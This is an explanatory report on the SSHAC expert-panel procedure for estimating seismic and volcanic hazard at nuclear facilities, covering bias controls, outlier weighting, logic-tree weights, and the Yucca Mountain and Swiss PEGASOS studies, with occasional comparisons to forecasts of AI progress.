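The larger studies have at least three workshops, each with a different purpose. Before the first, the organizers write a project plan, choose the participants and begin a shared database. A hazard analyst also runs early calculations to find which uncertain quantities affect the answer most. The first workshop covers those quantities and the available data, which resource experts present.

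The second workshop covers competing models. Proponents, including those of controversial models, present their case, and the evaluators question them about assumptions and evidence. If an important proponent can't attend, the leader of the evaluation team must make sure the team still hears that view. The evaluators may exclude a model, but they must document why.

The evaluators then build preliminary models in working meetings, and the hazard analyst calculates what the models imply. At the third workshop, the evaluators receive this feedback and learn, for instance, which branch of a logic tree (the diagram of alternative models and their weights) contributes most to the spread of results. The peer reviewers also question them directly at this workshop. Afterward, the evaluators revise the models and explain the final versions to the reviewers before the analyst runs the final calculations.

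This kind of feedback might have caught Livermore's problem with *a* and *b*, but experts who see the results early may adjust their inputs until the answer looks right.

### Keeping the answer out of sight

People who start from a number tend to stay too close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Seismic experts often know how much shaking a plant is designed to withstand, or what an earlier study found at the same site. An evaluator who notices that the preliminary hazard exceeds the design level may start to doubt the inputs that produced it, perhaps without realizing why.

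NRC therefore recommends hiding the absolute hazard values in the early calculations. The analyst picks a base case and divides every ground-motion value by the base case's value at a chosen annual frequency, such as one in 10,000, so the base case has a value of 1 at that frequency. If an alternative model has a value of 1.4, the evaluators know that it predicts 40% stronger shaking and deserves attention, but they don't know whether the plant can withstand that shaking. The annual frequencies stay visible, so the evaluators can still see whether a model matters for common shaking or only for very rare shaking.

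NRC also guards against experts anchoring on their own earlier work. It advises teams not to write up their preliminary models in detail, because someone who has spent weeks documenting a model will be reluctant to change it. When a sponsor has already chosen a reactor design with a certified limit on ground motion, NRC considers it very important that evaluators not know the numerical results midway through the study. Anthropic did nearly the opposite in its staff survey, whose title named the safeguards at stake.

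Besides anchoring, NRC warns that experts tend to be overconfident, to prefer models whose authors they know, to overrate an event that makes a good story, and to leave assumptions unstated. NRC says that the most effective remedy is to tell experts about these biases and encourage them to resist. It cites no particular study for this claim, and its discussion of bias is deliberately simple. The procedure also has colleagues and reviewers question the experts, which can expose an unstated assumption even if the expert who made it has forgotten the training.

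### How large a study

The NRC defines four levels of study. All four require the five essential features, including peer review during the work, so an ordinary hazard study does not automatically count as Level 1.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | About two | A small team, sometimes more than one | Two teams of five or more | Five to ten experts on each of two subjects, or four to six small teams |
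| Peer reviewers | About two | Two or more | About four to seven | Four to seven |
| Contact with outside experts | Little or none | Individual conversations | Workshops | Workshops |
| Cost | Lowest | Somewhat above Level 1 | Far above Level 2 | Somewhat above Level 3 |
| Time | Shortest | Slightly longer than Level 1 | Much longer than Level 2 | Similar to Level 3, or longer |

The big increase in effort is from Level 2 to Level 3. A typical Level 3 earthquake study has separate teams for earthquake sources and ground motion, so it needs at least 14 evaluators and reviewers, and managing the project takes at least half of one person's time. There are intermediate options, such as adding a single workshop to a Level 2 study.

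Level 3 and Level 4 studies differ mainly in who combines the judgments. At Level 3, the evaluators work as a team and agree on a single logic tree. Their leader, the technical integrator, is also an evaluator. At Level 4, each expert or small team builds a separate logic tree, and a technical facilitator/integrator, who does not act as an evaluator, combines the trees. The facilitator gives the trees equal weights by default and has to justify doing so. A Level 4 study therefore keeps a clearer record of who believed what. Evaluators in a Level 3 study are under more pressure to settle their differences or represent them jointly. The NRC regards the two levels as equally trustworthy, and most sponsors choose Level 3 because it is easier to manage. US plant owners reassessed their seismic hazards after the Fukushima disaster in 2011, and every US nuclear plant is now covered by a Level 3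 study.

The sponsor chooses the level, preferably after talking to the regulator. The choice depends on how dangerous the facility is, how uncertain and contested the science is, how closely the public is watching, and how much time and money are available. A sponsor gains "regulatory assurance" from a higher level, which NRC defines as confidence that the experts have properly considered the technical community's data, models and methods, and have represented the center, body and range appropriately. This assurance is not a measure of accuracy and is not based on a comparison of Brier scores.

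An expert study of volcanic hazard at Yucca Mountain took about two and a half years. The Department of Energy then used a very similar process for five studies of other questions about the repository, and each took about a year. According to NRC, the department saved time by using panels of only four or five people, holding the workshops close together, limiting the number of questions and binding the experts to a schedule by contract.

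AI forecasts can go out of date within a year. The SSHAC committee wanted a hazard estimate to stay stable for five to ten years unless significant new information appeared, but Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder moved by more than a year between December 2025 and April 2026. To update an old study under the NRC's method, a small team first does a Level 1 study with the new information and compares the result with the existing estimate. The sponsor can then keep the old study, revise the part that has changed or replace all of it.

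### Agreement about what?

Panel members who have studied the same evidence for a year may still disagree. The committee did not want to force them to agree, so it distinguished four types of consensus. The examples here are invented.

| Type | What all the experts accept | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same model or the same value | The largest possible earthquake on a fault has magnitude 7 |
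| 2 | The same probability distribution | There is a 60% chance that the limit is 7 and a 40% chance that it is 7.5 |
| 3 | A distribution that represents the panel | Members disagree, but 50–50 is a fair summary of their views |
| 4 | A distribution that represents the scientific community | Members disagree, but 70–30 is a fair summary of what informed experts think |

The committee sought only Type 4. Budnitz and colleagues argue that experts who cannot agree on the science can often agree on how to represent the range of opinion. They think public policy should rest on the knowledge of the whole informed community, of which a panel is only a sample. At Level 4 they therefore ask each expert to give their own assessment first and then to estimate the community's.

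Experts can agree about the community's views and still be wrong. They may know their own circle well but misjudge everyone else, and an ordinary survey can't check their judgments because the "informed" community consists of people who would have seen all the project's evidence. In 2012, the NRC changed the wording of the goal because people were treating it as a kind of poll. Evaluators now represent the range of "technically defensible interpretations", so they must consider the community's views but judge them by their technical support.

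The committee preferred equal weights, which make sense in the theory of combining expert judgments if the experts are equally informed and credible, and either independent of one another or equally dependent. Independence is unrealistic for people who read the same papers, so the committee aimed for equal dependence. Under its method, the experts receive the same data and discuss the same models until each can explain the others' reasoning. This gives up some of the canceling of errors that independent estimates provide, and equal weights will not correct any mistake the whole panel learns.

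### One expert in five, or one in a hundred

Equal weights cause problems when one expert's view is far from the rest. In one earlier study, an expert gave a probability of 100% to future earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the scale, throughout the northeastern United States. Budnitz and colleagues call an expert an outlier only if that expert's interpretation is very different from everyone else's and the other experts find that solid data or reasoning does not support it.

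If four experts give an event a probability of 10% and a fifth gives it 100%, a linear pool (a weighted average) with equal weights gives (4 × 10% + 100%)/5 = 28%, almost triple the estimate of the other four. This result is hard to object to if the aim is to represent the panel, because the outlier is one of its five members.

The committee's solution is for the facilitator to ask the panel, including the outlier, how many specialists in the wider community would support the extreme view. If they agree that only one seismicity expert in a hundred would, the facilitator can give the outlier a weight of 0.01 and the other four a combined weight of 0.99. The result is 0.99 × 10% + 0.01 × 100% = 10.9%.

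The lower weight corrects a sampling error. By chance or by design, the extreme view is far more common on the panel than in the community, much as a poll might include too many people from one town. The facilitator does not have to decide that the outlier is wrong. In principle the outlier can accept the weight too, since it reflects how common the view is in the community.

However, nobody has surveyed the hundred experts. If five in a hundred shared the extreme view, the answer would be 14.5%, and if ten did, it would be 19%. A facilitator who wanted a lower number could settle quickly on one in a hundred, or define the community so that it excluded people likely to agree with the outlier. Sponsors may also have a motive to prefer a lower number, since a higher hazard can mean a more expensive plant. In their preface to the 1997 report, the sponsors said it was their "firm belief" that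 the approach would allow essential downweighting of outliers. Because the other panelists judge whether the outlier's reasoning is sound, a majority who all missed the same problem could dismiss the one person who saw it.

The danger is greater in a field where opinion changes quickly. The AI Futures Project's November forecast of 2027 would have been much closer to the edge of the range of opinion a year earlier. A weight that accurately reflected opinion in 2025 would have been a poor guide to opinion in 2026, and an accurate weight for either year would not have shown which view was right.

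Under the current NRC guidance, however, evaluators should exclude an interpretation they consider indefensible, rather than give it a small weight just to seem inclusive. Excluding the outlier would give 10%. If the evaluators find the view defensible, they should include it in the distribution with whatever weight they can justify on technical grounds, even if only one person in a hundred holds it. They no longer need to guess how many people hold each view, but the distinction between unlikely and indefensible views becomes much more important. The written reasons for exclusion are the main protection against abuse, because reviewers and later readers can dispute them.

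### Reviewers who arrive early

Ordinary peer reviewers see a study when it is finished. If they discover that the experts overlooked an important model, the team may have to repeat most of the work, so there is strong pressure to leave the result alone. In a SSHAC study, the participatory peer review panel starts with the project plan and the choice of evaluators. In a Level 3 or 4 study its members then:

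- suggest proponents and resource experts whom the organizers have missed
- attend every workshop, meet the project's leaders at the end of each day and send written comments afterward
- send at least one observer to each formal working meeting
- question the evaluators directly at the third workshop
- review the final models before the last calculations, and then the draft report

The reviewers have no authority to choose the models or set the weights. NRC tells them to judge whether the evaluators have justified their choices, not whether they themselves would have made the same ones. If the evaluators give a model a weight of 10% and a reviewer thinks it deserves 40%, the reviewer can say that the evidence for 10% is weak and ask for better reasons, but can't insist on 40%. This keeps responsibility with the evaluators. A distribution can therefore pass review with weights that most of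 the reviewers would not have chosen, provided that the reasons are good enough.

The panel's independence has limits too. Its members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their employers. But the sponsor may help find candidates to chair the panel, and the chair chooses the other members together with the project manager, whom the sponsor appointed. The manager also passes the panel's comments to the evaluators. In 2012, the NRC urged panels to write consensus reports and make every effort to avoid ending with a minority view. A team can act more easily on a single clear message, but readers of the final report may never learn that a panel member had serious doubts.

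At the end, the panel sends the sponsor a closure letter stating whether the study met the requirements of its level and whether the evaluators adequately defended and documented their technical assessments. The reviewers must also be satisfied that the models capture the center, body and range. NRC states explicitly that no quantitative test for this exists, so the letter gives the informed opinion of reviewers who have watched the work from the beginning.

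The regulator can still accept the study, accept it with exceptions or reject it, although NRC considers rejection of a properly conducted study very unlikely. The regulator's staff usually observe the workshops and can ask questions at the end of each day, so they may already know the study's weak points.

It is less certain how well the procedure would work outside earthquake hazards. Budnitz and colleagues believed that its principles applied equally well to volcanoes, floods, nuclear plant safety and climate change. The National Academies panel that reviewed the 1997 report emphasized that the report's main use was for nuclear and other critical facilities. In 2018, the NRC judged that the procedure could be applied to other natural hazards, but that there was not yet enough experience to write detailed instructions for them.

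## From competing models to one distribution: the central and eastern United States study

A Level 3 study published in 2012 shows how a SSHAC team expresses scientific disagreement in numbers. It covers where earthquakes start in the central and eastern United States, how large they can get and how often they happen. EPRI, the Department of Energy and the NRC sponsored it to replace the two 1980s studies whose conflicting results had led to the SSHAC procedure. According to PreventionWeb's *Central and Eastern United States seismic source characterization for nuclear facilities*, the work ran from April 2008 to December 2011. The final report, EPRI/DOE/NRC's *Central and Eastern United States Seismic Source Characterization for Nuclear Facilities*, lists a 12-person evaluation team. Its leader, Kevin Coppersmith, later helped write the NRC's 2018 guidance.

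The team modeled only the sources of earthquakes. To find the hazard at a particular plant, an analyst has to combine this model with a separate one for ground motion, as the team did for seven test sites.

### What the team had to settle

In the western United States, analysts can start from mapped faults, but in the center and east, with very few exceptions, nobody knows which faults caused past moderate and large earthquakes. Written records go back only about 200 years in most of the region, which is short compared with the time between large earthquakes. The team therefore relied heavily on the pattern of past earthquakes, including prehistoric ones that geologists infer from disturbed soil. At the second workshop, experts discussed how well this evidence establishes the place, size and date of an earthquake, and how well the past pattern predicts future earthquakes. They also discussed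 whether satellite measurements showing almost no ground movement are evidence against large future earthquakes.

EPRI's *Conceptual Seismic Source Characterization Framework*, the chapter on the study's approach, explains how the team handled such questions. Each question became a node in a logic tree, and each credible answer became a branch with a weight, with the weights at each node adding up to 1. If the data favored neither of two answers, each got 0.5. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 meant a slight preference, and 0.9 and 0.1 a strong one. The team conceded that it rarely had a quantitative basis for the exact numbers. It also left out distinctions that made little difference to the hazard, such as alternative boundaries for the Charlevoix zone in Quebec.

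| Question | Weights | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Should zones differ in the kind of earthquake expected, or mainly in the largest possible magnitude? | Kind of earthquake 0.6, magnitude 0.4 | The more detailed zones can use more of the relevant information |
| Does the largest possible magnitude depend on whether the crust has stretched in the last 250 million years or so? | Yes 0.6, no 0.4 | The statistical difference is marginal |
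| Where does the stretched crust end? | Narrow boundary 0.8, wide 0.2 | The data support the narrow one better |
| Does the Meers fault in Oklahoma run 30 km farther northwest than most maps show? | No 0.9, yes 0.1 | One researcher proposed it, on inconclusive evidence |

A tree can also represent answers that depend on each other. The Meers fault seems to produce earthquakes in clusters, with hundreds of thousands of years between clusters. The team gave a weight of 0.8 to the current cluster continuing and 0.2 to it having ended. They allowed similar earthquakes to move to other nearby faults only if the cluster had ended, and gave that possibility a weight of 0.1. The combination therefore gets 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 of the total weight. Livermore's calculation in the 1980s went wrong partly because it treated two linked numbers as independent.

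The study's published results contained an error despite careful weighting and continuous peer review. EPRI reported that the error, in the maximum magnitudes for several zones, was discovered in mid-2014, more than two years after the team had finished.

### Is New Madrid shutting down?

The three largest earthquakes in the region's recorded history struck around New Madrid, Missouri, in the winter of 1811–1812. Strong shaking can liquefy wet sand and force it up through the soil, and geologists can date the deposits. EPRI summarizes evidence of similar earthquakes around the years 900 and 1450. The average interval is therefore about 500 years, but the dating is uncertain, and the average could be anywhere from 200 to 800.

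The satellite data suggest otherwise. If a fault is building up to another earthquake, the ground on either side should slowly move. A 2009 analysis by Calais and Stein found movement of between 0 and 1.4 mm a year. The upper figure fits magnitude 7 earthquakes every 600 to 1,500 years. But at 0.2 mm a year, also within that range, the two meters or so of slip that such an earthquake releases would take 10,000 years to accumulate. Some researchers concluded that New Madrid was at the end of a cluster of earthquakes and might be going quiet.

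Others had a physical model in which a weak zone deep in the crust loads the faults, and the movement between earthquakes may be too small for satellites to detect. Newer measurements suggested even less strain than that model predicts. An independent panel reviewed the claim that the process behind the earthquakes had stopped, and judged it unlikely.

The evaluation team turned the dispute into three branches:

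- All three main faults continue at their recent rate (0.9).
- The system is shutting down, and only the region's background earthquakes remain (0.05).
- Only one of the faults, the Reelfoot thrust, is still active, at a lower rate (0.05).

The study gave three reasons for the low weight on a shutdown. The satellite record is short, strain may build up unevenly over periods that short, and scientists don't understand well how movement at the surface relates to the strain that earthquakes release. These reasons support a low weight, but they don't explain why it should be 0.05 rather than 0.15.

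The exact weight matters little here, though weights matter much more when the dangerous branch is unlikely. If the team had given the first branch a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.9, the mean rate of large earthquakes would have fallen by less than half.

### The arithmetic of a logic tree

An analyst calculates a result for every path through the tree and multiplies the weights along the path. The mean is the sum of each path's weight times its result:

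mean = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

Suppose three models give different annual rates for some level of shaking.

| Annual rate | Weight | Weight × rate | Share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.3 | 0.000003 | 1% |
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.00005 | 20% |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.0002 | 79% |
| **Mean** | | **0.000253** | |

The mean is about once in 4,000 years. The weighted median, the value at which the running total of the weights passes one half, is 0.0001, or once in 10,000 years. The highest branch has a fifth of the weight but accounts for 79% of the mean. Moving another 0.1 of weight from the middle branch to the highest would raise the mean by 36% and leave the median unchanged. For this reason, analysts report the spread across the branches along with the mean, usually as fractiles, such as the values below which 5%, 50% or 95% of the weight lies.

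The same formula gives a linear pool when each branch is an expert and each *r* is that expert's probability for an event. Experts can also pool whole distributions by averaging the probabilities they give to each possible outcome. If one expert is fairly sure that automated AI research will arrive around 2028 and another is fairly sure of 2040, an equally weighted pool has two peaks. Its mean is 2034, a year that neither expert thinks likely, so a reader needs to see the whole distribution.

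A linear pool also can't be more confident than its most confident member. Suppose two forecasters both start at 50%, and each then finds evidence that raises their probability to 80%. Averaging gives 80%. If their evidence is independent, their individual odds of 4 to 1 should multiply to 16 to 1, or 94%. If they found the same evidence, 80% is right. SSHAC evaluators all study the same database, so simple averaging suits them better than it would suit people who had worked separately.

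The spread is harder to interpret than the mean. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a chapter of the review of the 1997 guidance, points out that the spread depends on which of several legitimate models the analyst picks. For example, two analysts might study a region that has one damaging earthquake a century and is divided into ten equal parts, one of which contains a power plant. The first treats every part as equally likely to be hit, which gives the plant's part a rate of one in 1,000 a year. The second thinks that all the earthquakes come from a single hidden fault, which is equally likely to lie in any part. The second analyst's tree has nine branches with a rate of zero and one with a rate of one in 100, so the mean for the plant's part is again one in 1,000, but the median is zero. A regulator who used the median would reach opposite conclusions from the two analyses,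 even though both rest on the same knowledge.

The reviewers did not think the mean was always enough. They thought a cautious owner should allow for the possibility that it will change during a plant's life, because strengthening a finished plant is expensive and a later drop in the estimate saves little. They suggested publishing each expert's own mean as a rough guide to how far the overall mean might move, but admitted that this works only if one of the present experts turns out to be right. The AI Futures Project already does something similar by giving a separate forecast for each author.

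### What belongs in the distribution

A SSHAC team's final distribution should represent the center, body and range of technically defensible interpretations. In the example with three rates, the range runs from 0.00001 to 0.001, and the body is how the weight is spread between them. The center is the best estimate, but the NRC does not specify whether to use the mean or the median, which differ here by a factor of 2.5.

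The committee's original goal in 1997 was to represent "the views of the informed technical community", which the NRC's *Glossary of Key Terms* calls a hypothetical construct. Since the NRC changed the wording in 2012, models can be kept or dropped based on how well the evidence supports them rather than how popular they are.

The central and eastern study came out in the same year and reflects both ideas. Its goal is stated in the new wording, but when the team set weights, it still considered how much support each alternative would have among experts who had seen all the evidence. It also gave the longer Meers fault a low weight, partly because few experts accepted it. Perhaps this is unavoidable, since other specialists' views are some evidence of what is defensible.

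NRC objects to giving an indefensible view a token weight instead of leaving it out, because that undermines the evaluation, makes the calculation larger and can have unforeseen effects on the hazard. If someone adds a fourth branch to the example for a model that nobody believes, with a rate of 0.01 and a weight of 0.01, and scales the other weights down to fit, the mean rises by 39% and the new branch accounts for more than a quarter of it.

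EPRI's example of a model to exclude is one that predicts orders of magnitude more earthquakes than the record contains. The case for excluding a "zoneless" model was less clear. This model would have spread all known earthquakes, including prehistoric ones, smoothly over the map without boundaries. The team dropped it because geologists have searched some areas carefully for prehistoric earthquakes and others not at all, but hoped that later work would make it usable. Although the team did not reject the model as wrong, the published range makes no allowance for it.

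The NRC also warns that distributions tend to be too narrow, partly because people underestimate their own ignorance and partly because experts may consider only published models, which may all fall within a small part of what is possible. Evaluators may therefore need to build new models, which the guidance allows.

The choice of models can matter more than their weights. *Toward a ground-motion logic tree for probabilistic seismic hazard assessment in Europe* (2012) found that the selection of ground-motion models influenced the hazard more than the weights then assigned to them. In the example with three rates, removing the top branch cuts the mean to about a quarter of its value. A reviewer with limited time might do better to question which models were excluded than to argue over whether a weight should be 0.6 or 0.7.

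### Are the weights probabilities?

The weights at a node are probabilities in the ordinary sense only if the branches cover every possibility and no two can be true together. In 2008 Bommer and Scherbaum questioned whether logic trees meet these conditions in practice. The central and eastern team acknowledged the objection but used a tree as a practical way to represent the alternatives. Bommer later helped write the NRC's 2018 guidance, which still relies on logic trees.

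The study's own tree illustrates the difficulty. Its two main approaches to drawing zones share a great deal, including their sources of large earthquakes. Such overlap can distort an average. For example, if someone adds a slightly altered copy of one of two equally weighted models and then weights all three equally, that model's central idea gets two thirds of the total weight instead of half. The New Madrid branches don't overlap, but they are incomplete. Three faults that may each be active or inactive allow eight combinations, and the tree includes only three. The team may have had good reasons to leave out the other five.

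EPRI nevertheless describes a weight as the team's assessment that a branch is the correct one, and NRC defines it in nearly the same way. This interpretation is hard to defend if every model is a simplification.

Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, replies that the rules of probability are an obstacle only if one takes the branches to be true models. MacGillivray (2020), in *Handling Uncertainty in Models of Seismic and Postseismic Hazards*, reports a similar defense by Marzocchi and Jordan, in which a weight is the probability that a model is the best of those available. Ties aside, exactly one model in any set is the best, so the conditions hold automatically. California's official earthquake forecasts now use this interpretation, whereas earlier versions described the weights as probabilities that a model represented "the true state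 of nature".

The interpretation affects what counts as a good reason for a weight. An early California forecast gave more weight to models for which more data were available. Page and Carlson objected that the amount of data has nothing to do with whether a model is true. MacGillivray thinks the practice is reasonable if the question is which model is best to use now.

This defense removes the formal problem, but a 90% probability then means only that a model has a 90% chance of being the best available. Its earthquake rate could still be wrong. If all the models omit the same process, changing their weights will not correct the mean. California's second forecast left out ruptures that spread from one fault to another, because scientists did not understand them well enough to model them. A tree for automated AI research would have the same weakness if every model in it missed the same bottleneck.

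MacGillivray concludes that the results are probabilities conditional on a body of knowledge, which may be strong or weak. He wants assessors to tell decision-makers how strong that knowledge is, for instance by stating how much they expect to revise their probabilities when new data arrive. This seems the most defensible position, because it keeps the arithmetic without claiming that the list of models is complete. However, Taroni, Marzocchi and Selva (2014), in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, argue that logic trees have conceptual and practical drawbacks, and discuss ensemble modeling alongside them. Motaghed, Eftekhari and colleagues (2023), in *Logic tree branches’ weights in the probabilistic seismic hazard analysis*, were still trying to make sense of the weights, and proposed combining two interpretations of probability to do so.

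Seismologists now score forecasting models against later earthquakes, and MacGillivray suggests using the same tests to compare ways of obtaining weights from experts. But most of the earthquakes in these tests are small, and seismologists disagree about whether large ones are fundamentally the same.

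## Yucca Mountain and Switzerland: what the procedure produced and how it was attacked

Two long-running cases show what the SSHAC procedure produces when a sponsor uses it twice on the same question. At Yucca Mountain, Nevada, the Department of Energy planned to bury highly radioactive waste near several small, geologically young volcanoes. It needed the probability that a dike, a sheet of rising magma, would cut through the repository. A panel of ten experts estimated this probability in 1996, and a panel of eight had estimated it again by 2008. In Switzerland, the owners of the country's nuclear plants paid for an earthquake study and then for a refined version, which the regulator rejected.

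### The volcano estimate, done twice

USGS (2009), a US Geological Survey review of experience with the procedure, describes both volcano studies as Level 4, in which each expert or small team builds a separate model. The organizers of the first study picked ten experts from 70 candidates and gave them workshops, two field trips and about 15 years of geological data.

Each expert decided which past eruptions to count, how many more might be hidden, and where new ones were likely. The analysts then divided the region into one-kilometer squares. They multiplied each square's rate of volcanic events by the chance that a dike from that square would reach the repository, then added the results for all the squares. The study's report, *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (1996), gives annual frequencies, which the table converts into dikes per billion years.

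| Expert | Mean | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Duffield | 1.6 | 0.09–4.3 |
| McBirney | 4.3 | 0.7–18 |
| Walker | 5.8 | 1.0–15 |
| Kuntz | 9.9 | 0.3–31 |
| Crowe | 11 | 0.7–35 |
| Carlson | 14 | 1.0–45 |
| Fisher | 18 | 3.4–41 |
| Sheridan | 18 | 2.9–47 |
| Hackett | 30 | 5.6–78 |
| Thompson | 33 | 7.2–74 |
| **Equal-weight combination** | **15** | **0.5–49** |

The highest mean is about 20 times the lowest. Duffield's mean is so low because he relied heavily on the most recent past and expected eruptions to stay in Crater Flat, a basin west of the mountain. Hackett's estimate depended partly on where he drew the boundary of the active zone, which included the repository if he used the eruptions of the past five million years but not if he used only those of the past million.

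The combined mean of 15 per billion years amounts to one chance in about 6,700 over the 10,000 years that the repository's safety assessment covered. No single expert determines the mean, which would be 12.5 without Thompson and 16 without Duffield. In the Livermore earthquake study of the 1980s, by contrast, one member of the ground-motion panel with extreme estimates could change the mean greatly.

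Disagreement between the experts accounts for only about a third of the total variance. The rest is the experts' individual uncertainty, and the largest part of that, about 40%, comes from estimating a rate from very few eruptions.

To estimate what a different panel would have concluded, the analysts also simulated 1,000 new panels, each made by drawing ten experts at random, with replacement, from the original ten. A rough calculation from the ten experts' mean estimates gives a result between about 9 and 20 per billion years for 90% of such panels. The analysts concluded that repeating the whole process would probably not give a significantly different result.

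This test is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the ten experts are representative of all qualified experts, and it can't detect an error they all share. The procedure also makes a favorable result more likely. USGS expects experts to widen their distributions as they learn about their colleagues' views, so that each comes closer to covering the whole panel's range. Some of the disagreement between experts then becomes uncertainty within each expert's model, which makes the panel look more stable whether or not its estimates are correct.

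An aerial magnetic survey in 1999 prompted the repeat study by suggesting that more volcanoes might lie buried near the mountain than the panel had assumed. Perry (2003), in *Volcanic Hazard Assessment at the Proposed Yucca Mountain High-Level Radioactive Waste Repository*, estimated that possible buried volcanoes to the south and west would raise the hazard by about 40%. Perry, Cogbill and colleagues, in *Updating an Expert Elicitation in the Light of New Data*, considered that buried volcanoes to the east could raise it tenfold.

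The Department of Energy paid for drilling, dating and a more detailed magnetic survey. *The impact of new data on an expert elicitation of the probability* (2008) describes the results. Most of the buried volcanic rock was more than about five million years old, and the younger eruptions were all to the south and west. The new panel's eight experts built completely new models. Their combined 90% interval ran from about 0.6 to 100 per billion years. The mean was slightly higher than in 1996, and the median slightly lower.

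The analysts' prediction therefore held for the mean. Their simulated panels had also suggested that the top of the interval was stable, but it doubled. The experts became less certain after a decade of new data because they considered a broader range of models and more complicated eruptions. In one expert's model in *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis Update (PVHA-U) for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008), eruptions come in cycles, and the region may be inside a cycle, between cycles or, over the next million years, at the start of a new one. The 1996 interval was probably too narrow at the top, which fits the NRC's warning that experts' distributions tend to be too narrow.

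The small change in the mean is also only modest evidence for the procedure. The same team of facilitators ran both studies, and the mean changed little partly because drilling showed that the rock to the east was not young. If it had been young, the experts could have correctly raised their estimate tenfold.

### Switzerland's rejected study

In 1999, the Swiss nuclear regulator, now called ENSI, required plant owners to update a hazard study from 1975. The owners' association, swissnuclear, paid for a Level 4 study called PEGASOS, which ended in 2004 and was the first use of the SSHAC procedure outside the United States. Four teams of three experts modeled the sources of earthquakes, five experts modeled ground motion in rock, and four modeled how the soil under each plant changes the shaking. According to USGS, all the experts were from European countries, but the facilitators were American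 because nobody in Europe had equivalent experience.

PEGASOS put the earthquake hazard higher than earlier studies had, and its results had a wide spread. ENSI, the regulator, describes its assessment of the project as mainly positive in its summary, *PEGASOS*. It took measures to make the plants safer in earthquakes and suggested refinements that might reduce the spread.

The owners had more basic doubts. In November 2004, swissnuclear held a review meeting that included people from outside the project. According to a project paper quoted by energisch.ch (2013), a critic's website, the participants raised issues about the source models, the ground-motion models, the treatment of variability and the basic methodology. Renault (2014), in *Approach and challenges for the seismic hazard assessment of nuclear power plants*, writes that the owners then decided to collect new data and refine the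 study to reduce the uncertainties. The aim was reasonable, but it meant that everyone involved knew what kind of answer the sponsor hoped for.

The experts began work on the PEGASOS Refinement Project in September 2008, and swissnuclear submitted the report in December 2013. ENSI was both the regulator and the participatory peer reviewer, so it commented on the study as it went along and also decided whether to accept it.

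ENSI rejected the results in April 2015. It praised the project's new data and methods and found the ground-motion and soil models suitable for further use, but it called the source model "deficient and not acceptable" (ENSI, 2015), and a hazard estimate needs all three parts. According to ENSI's later *PEGASOS* update on the new hazard assumptions, part of the reason was that it became clear only late in the project that changes to the source model significantly affected the hazard. By then the source experts had no opportunity to question or confirm their assessments.

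In its reply, swissnuclear (2015) lists six objections from ENSI's review team, including the scope of the experts' assessments, the largest possible magnitudes, the earthquake catalog and the treatment of uncertainty. It also points out that a participatory reviewer should follow a project's activities as they occur, which is a fair complaint because ENSI had been present from the beginning. But ENSI also describes a failure within the project, where the source experts learned too late which of their assumptions mattered most. The original PEGASOS study had a related problem when information about the earthquake sources reached the ground-motion experts late and delayed their work.

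ENSI then replaced the rejected source model with one from the Swiss Seismological Service and kept the project's other two parts. In May 2016 it ordered the plants to use the results. ENSI's *Updated seismic hazard assumptions require new safety cases to be drawn up* says the combined model gave a higher hazard in most cases than either the refinement project or the Seismological Service had found. The plants' owners had to submit new safety cases in stages by 2020.

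A combination can exceed both of its parents if each parent has one high part and one low part. The following numbers are invented.

| Model | Damaging earthquakes per 1,000 years | Chance that one shakes the plant too hard | Dangerous shaking per 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement project | 1 | 2% | 2 |
| Seismological Service | 2 | 1% | 2 |
| Hybrid | 2 | 2% | 4 |

In the real case, the hybrid differs from the refinement project only in its source model, so where the hybrid shows more hazard, the Seismological Service's source model must imply more hazard than the project's. Where the hybrid also exceeds the Service's own result, the project's models of ground motion and soil must imply more hazard than the Service's. The differences in the source models and in the ground motion and soil models therefore ran in opposite directions and partly canceled in the totals. Two forecasts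 of automated AI research could agree on a date in the same way, if one assumed fast gains in coding and a tight limit on computing power and the other assumed the reverse.

The regulator assembled the estimate that the Swiss plants had to use, rather than taking it from a single SSHAC study. It did so after the experts had finished their work, and no panel had evaluated that combination of models as a whole.

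### The critics and their answers

The best-known attack on PEGASOS came from Jens-Uwe Klügel of the Gösgen nuclear plant, one of the plants in the study. In a 2005 article in *Engineering Geology*, he criticized how the SSHAC method handles uncertainty and combines expert opinion, and used his own calculations to argue that the results were too high. Musson, who later defended logic trees, and other participants in the project replied in the same journal that Klügel had misunderstood the role of uncertainty in hazard analysis. They also argued that his calculations were separate hazard estimates with questionable assumptions, so they did not validate anything and unsurprisingly gave different answers.

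The participants were right on this last point. A second model's results don't prove the first model wrong unless there is an independent reason to trust the second more. But the same argument limits the participants' own defense, because they had no outcomes to support their results either. Both sides also had a stake in the dispute, since Klügel worked for a plant that might have had to pay for a higher hazard estimate and the participants were defending their own work.

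The National Research Council's *Letter Report of the Panel on Seismic Hazard Evaluation* (1995) raised more general problems with a draft of the guidance that the committee published in 1997. The panel was concerned that the facilitator could act as a "super expert" and overrule the others, and it warned against creating an apparent consensus where none existed. It also saw a contradiction in the committee wanting different groups using its method to reach comparable results while giving a great deal of power to one person without clearly stating that person's qualifications.

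The panel's final review, the National Research Council's *Summary and Conclusions*, is more favorable. It was impressed by the idea of a facilitator and agreed that careful choice of experts and skillful discussion can improve a study. However, it still had several reservations:

- It was not sure that experts can assess the views of the whole informed community.
- It found the recommended statistics more sophisticated, at times, than the data or the purpose warranted.
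- It thought that combining opinions by judgment might be at least as valid as using a formula.
- It had asked the committee to document which lessons came from which earlier studies, and the committee had not given the details.

Later guidance addresses some of these reservations. The NRC's 2012 change of goal addresses the first, and Level 3 studies depend less on a single facilitator. The shortage of independent people is harder to solve. USGS observed that only five or six American scientists stood out as leaders in estimating ground motion, and that they had appeared in one major study after another for 20 years. *PEGASOS Refinement Project* (Renault, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2013), the report on the Swiss refinement project, lists as an author Coppersmith, who also led the central and eastern United States study. Studies with so many people in common may agree because those people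 bring the same habits of thought to each one.

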